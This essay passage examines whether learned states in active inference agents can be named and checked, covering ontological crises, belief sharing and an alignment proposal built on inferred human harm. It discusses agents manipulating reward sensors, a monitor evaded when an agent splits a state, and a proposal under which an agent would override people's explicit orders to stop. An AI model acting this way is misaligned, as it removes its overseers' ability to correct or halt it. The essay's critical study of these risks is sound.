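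The theorems also hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately true. Suppose two animals are equally common and each look identifies the right one with probability 0.9. One look reduces the uncertainty about the animal from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so redundancy is a poor approximation. If each part contains five independent looks, only about 0.04 bits remain.

This is a good reply to the worry that a learned state could mean anything, but it applies only when the two models make the same predictions about the observations in question and agree on how to divide them. An agent that lumps hawks and parrots together, for example, doesn't make the same predictions as a person who can tell them apart. Some data also have no natural latent. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find it and choose the words.

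Wentworth and Lorell point out that people, and different neural networks, often arrive at similar concepts in practice. This makes it more likely that an agent with good enough observations will find a state for hawks. It helps less with states such as the 64 events in a ball's chaotic path, which match no human concepts.

A guaranteed match also applies only to the models being compared. If learning changes an agent's predictions or its states, someone has to check the conditions for the guarantee again. Fixed variables like AXIOM's avoid this problem, and expiry rules can limit it for other variables. Explicit probabilities alone don't avoid or limit it.

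### Explanations and self-reports

Albarracin and colleagues suggested in 2023 adding levels that monitor an agent's own processing so that the agent can explain itself. The lowest level chooses actions, the next controls attention, and the highest represents awareness of where attention is directed. Each higher level treats the beliefs of the level below as data. A language model could then turn the results into a report in ordinary words.

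This system would not detect a wrong name. Suppose someone has named state 4 "hawk", but the agent uses it equally often for hawks and parrots. If the agent gives state 4 a probability of 0.95, the report would be "I am 95% sure that this is a hawk", when the chance of a hawk is at most about 52%. An auditor who checked the calculations would find no mistake, because 0.95 is the correct probability for state 4. The higher levels wouldn't detect the wrong name either, since they receive the probability of state 4 and have no separate way to check it against the bird.

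An explanation can avoid this error by leaving out the name. Wilson and colleagues describe a chain from the agent's beliefs, through its preferences and expected free energy, to its choice of action. For the beam agent, such an explanation might be "it moved the load to position 9 because slot 2 had a probability of 0.9, and slot 2 predicts the most bending there". An engineer can check every part of that without knowing how the beam is clamped. The explanation is less useful for judging whether the agent understood the situation, which requires a tested name for slot 2.

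### Preferences over observations

Designers of active inference agents usually set preferences over observations instead of hidden states. This protects the agent's goals from many of the changes that make names wrong, since renumbering the states doesn't change C, the array that holds the preferences.

The protection is weaker if a learned step produces the observations. The beam agent prefers high values on its bending scale, and that scale differs from cluster to cluster. Torzoni and colleagues write that the same observation "acquires different meanings across operating regimes".

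Suppose bending ranges up to 2 millimeters in one cluster and up to 12 in another, and the program divides each range into six equal steps. A bend of 2 millimeters then scores 6 in the first cluster, while a bend of 5 millimeters scores only 3 in the second, so the agent would prefer the smaller bend. If someone repeated the clustering and a recording moved to the other cluster, the same bend could get a different score without anyone editing the preferences.

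This doesn't appear to have caused much trouble in the published simulations, where the clusters stayed fixed while the agent worked. But the agent's goal depends on a discovered variable, even though its preferences are defined only over an observation.

Wilson and colleagues argue that, as agents explore more to resolve ambiguity, people who want to control them effectively will have to shift from restricting them externally to adjusting their preferences. Preferences are straightforward to adjust in a hand-built maze where the observations are called "Cheese" and "Shock". But someone adjusting the beam agent's preference for a score of 6 would first have to find out how much bending a 6 represents in each cluster.

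Another weakness of preferences over observations is that designers usually care about the world, not the sensors. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) notes that a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want, and that an agent may try to manipulate the system that produces it. A beam agent with a faulty sensor could get high scores without bending the beam much. Goals defined over hidden states could get closer to what the designers want, but they depend on what those states mean.

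### Goals and rules written over states

If an agent's goal is defined over the states of its model, changing the model can leave the goal undefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The models in de Blanc's paper have hidden states, a transition matrix for each action (much like B in an active inference agent) and a matrix of observation probabilities (much like A).

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four locations. It can tell whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. The goal had been state 4, counting from the left, so a program that kept this number would send the agent one step short of the end.

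de Blanc's solution is to translate the goal using the structure of the two models and ignore the labels. A program searches for a mapping from the new states to the old ones, and another in the opposite direction, so that each model can reproduce the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergences. In the best of ten runs, the new right end corresponded to the old right end, so the goal kept its intended target.

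The right end is an easy case because the agent can recognize it. Suppose the goal had been the third location from the left, which looks the same as the second. Under de Blanc's published mapping, the new third location would be worth about 0.5 and the new fourth location would be worth 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. The designers might have wanted that if they chose the third location because it was next to the right end, but not if they were counting from the left. No one could tell which they meant from the two models alone.

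de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. The search also found several different solutions, depending on where it started. But it shows that a goal can sometimes survive a change of model without anyone having to reattach the names.

Safety checks can fail in the same way. Suppose a monitor stops the animal agent whenever the probability of "hawk" exceeds 0.5. The agent later starts using a separate state for young hawks. When it sees one, it gives the new state a probability of 0.8 and the old hawk state 0.2, so the monitor does nothing. Adding the new state to the rule would fix the check, but someone would first have to notice that it was missing. Testing the monitor regularly on known hawks, including young ones, would reveal the problem.

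### Agents that share beliefs

Agents that share beliefs also need to know what each other's states stand for. *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) describes three birds watching for predators, which could form a more precise belief by combining what each of them sees. According to the paper, this requires "an isomorphism between the beliefs of one agent and those of another", meaning that the beliefs they share must have matching structures. The agents also need a common way of expressing those beliefs.

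A simple approach is for agents to pass their probabilities directly to each other. Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Belief sharing* with agents that search for an object on a network of locations. Each agent treats another's belief about location 3, for example, as evidence about its own location 3. This was possible because the researchers gave all the agents the same list of locations.

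If two agents had each learned their own list, the messages could mislead them. In this simulation, seeing the object is four times as likely when it is at the agent's location as when it isn't. Suppose there are two possible locations, both equally likely at first, and the second agent has numbered them the other way round. If the first agent sees the object at its location 1 and passes this evidence on, the second agent will become 80% sure that the object is in the wrong place.

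Çatal and colleagues found a different problem, which arises even when agents have matching lists. Agents that share their full beliefs count the same prior beliefs repeatedly. If two agents both start with a probability of 0.6 for one of two locations and learn nothing new, repeated sharing raises that probability to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. In their simulations, this led to echo chambers and made agents ignore their own observations, so they kept believing an object was at a location even after going there and not finding it.

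Having the agents share only the evidence from their latest observations prevented both problems. These agents found the object about as often as those that shared full beliefs, and more often than agents that didn't communicate. But sharing evidence doesn't correct mismatched lists, because the agents still have to know which locations on their lists correspond.

Agents can learn to communicate when their beliefs already have the same structure. Friston and colleagues simulated a young agent that learned a language by observing the same scenes as agents that already used it. In another simulation, three agents with no language developed a common one. But agents that had discovered different states, such as "large bird" and "colorful bird", would also need to work out where their concepts overlap.

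### An alignment proposal that depends on learned states

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* goes further than sharing beliefs and proposes that an AI agent should learn a model of another agent's model. Lancelot Da Costa and his colleagues suggest that, by learning how a person expects and wants the world to be, an AI agent could act to fulfill that person's preferences. They illustrate this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, especially the First Law, which forbids robots to harm people or let them come to harm.

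The proposal defines a person's well-being as the log evidence for that person's own model of the world, and harm as its negative. The harm is 0.11 nats if the person's model gave what happened a probability of 0.9, and 4.61 nats if it gave a probability of 0.01. The AI agent would infer this quantity and prefer it to be low. Some steps in the proposal depend on a person being able to identify what a state or variable stands for.

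| Step | What a person has to identify |
|---|---|
| Learn a model of the world | Nothing, unless people want to understand or check the model |
| Pick out the people in it | Which variables stand for people |
| Infer a person's own model | Which parts of it are beliefs and which are preferences |
| Act to keep harm low | Whether the inferred "harm" really is harm |

The researchers list interpretability as a requirement for the learned models and argue that their building blocks meet it because each one describes simple dynamics. Simple dynamics would help an engineer follow how state 12 leads to state 15, but not work out which state stands for a person.

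Built-in knowledge could help the agent pick out people. The researchers suggest starting with principles that human infants seem to know, such as that agents, unlike objects, can interact at a distance. People would then design some of the variables involved, rather than leaving the agent to create them all as it learns. But two magnets also interact at a distance, and a program that applied the principle strictly would treat at least one of them as an agent. It would still have to distinguish people from other agents.

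Defining harm in terms of log evidence has an advantage, because log evidence doesn't depend on how the states are numbered. The AI agent could calculate harm to a person correctly even if its version of the person's model listed the states in a different order.

But "harm" is also a name that someone has attached to a number. In active inference, a model's expectations can also serve as its preferences, and the proposal relies on this. A commuter might expect the train to be late every morning and hate it. An AI agent that learned only what the commuter expects would treat a late train as harmless and a punctual one as harmful. To avoid this, the agent would have to separate the commuter's predictions from their wants, and the commuter's behavior may fit several ways of separating them. The researchers defend their definition by noting that it is fairly well established in the active inference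 literature and that models using it reproduce known behavior of biological groups under harm.

The AI agent's main preference is about an inferred variable, so the proposal also loses some of the protection that comes from setting preferences over observations. The researchers acknowledge that the agent's estimate of a person's well-being will depend on how it models that person. They say that the ability to represent other agents with different generative models "remains to be developed".

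In their 2026 study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Albarracin and colleagues tested a small part of this idea. Each agent gave a weight of λ to the other player's results and 1 − λ to its own. When λ was zero, learning to predict the other player did not produce cooperation. Cooperation lasted only when both agents gave enough weight to each other's results, and an agent that cared much more than its partner could be exploited.

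A player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 5 for betraying a cooperative partner, who gets nothing. The agent weights its partner's points by λ and its own by 1 − λ. In a single round with a partner who is certain to cooperate, cooperation therefore scores 3 and betrayal scores 5 × (1 − λ), so cooperation scores higher only if λ is above 0.4. This supports the warning in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that empathy alone doesn't guarantee benevolence, since the agent must also give enough weight to its partner's welfare. The game doesn't test whether an agent can identify harm, because the researchers supplied the four possible states and the table of points that stood for each player's welfare.

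Mistakes about harm could be hard to correct. According to the proposal, such an agent would do what it calculated to be better for people even if they explicitly ordered it not to. An order to stop might therefore not be enough if the agent had learned the wrong variable for harm. The proposal suggests limiting what these agents can do until they understand well enough what benefits people. To decide when to lift the limits, people would have to find the variable that the agent treats as harm and test it on cases like the late train, where a person expects something they don't want.
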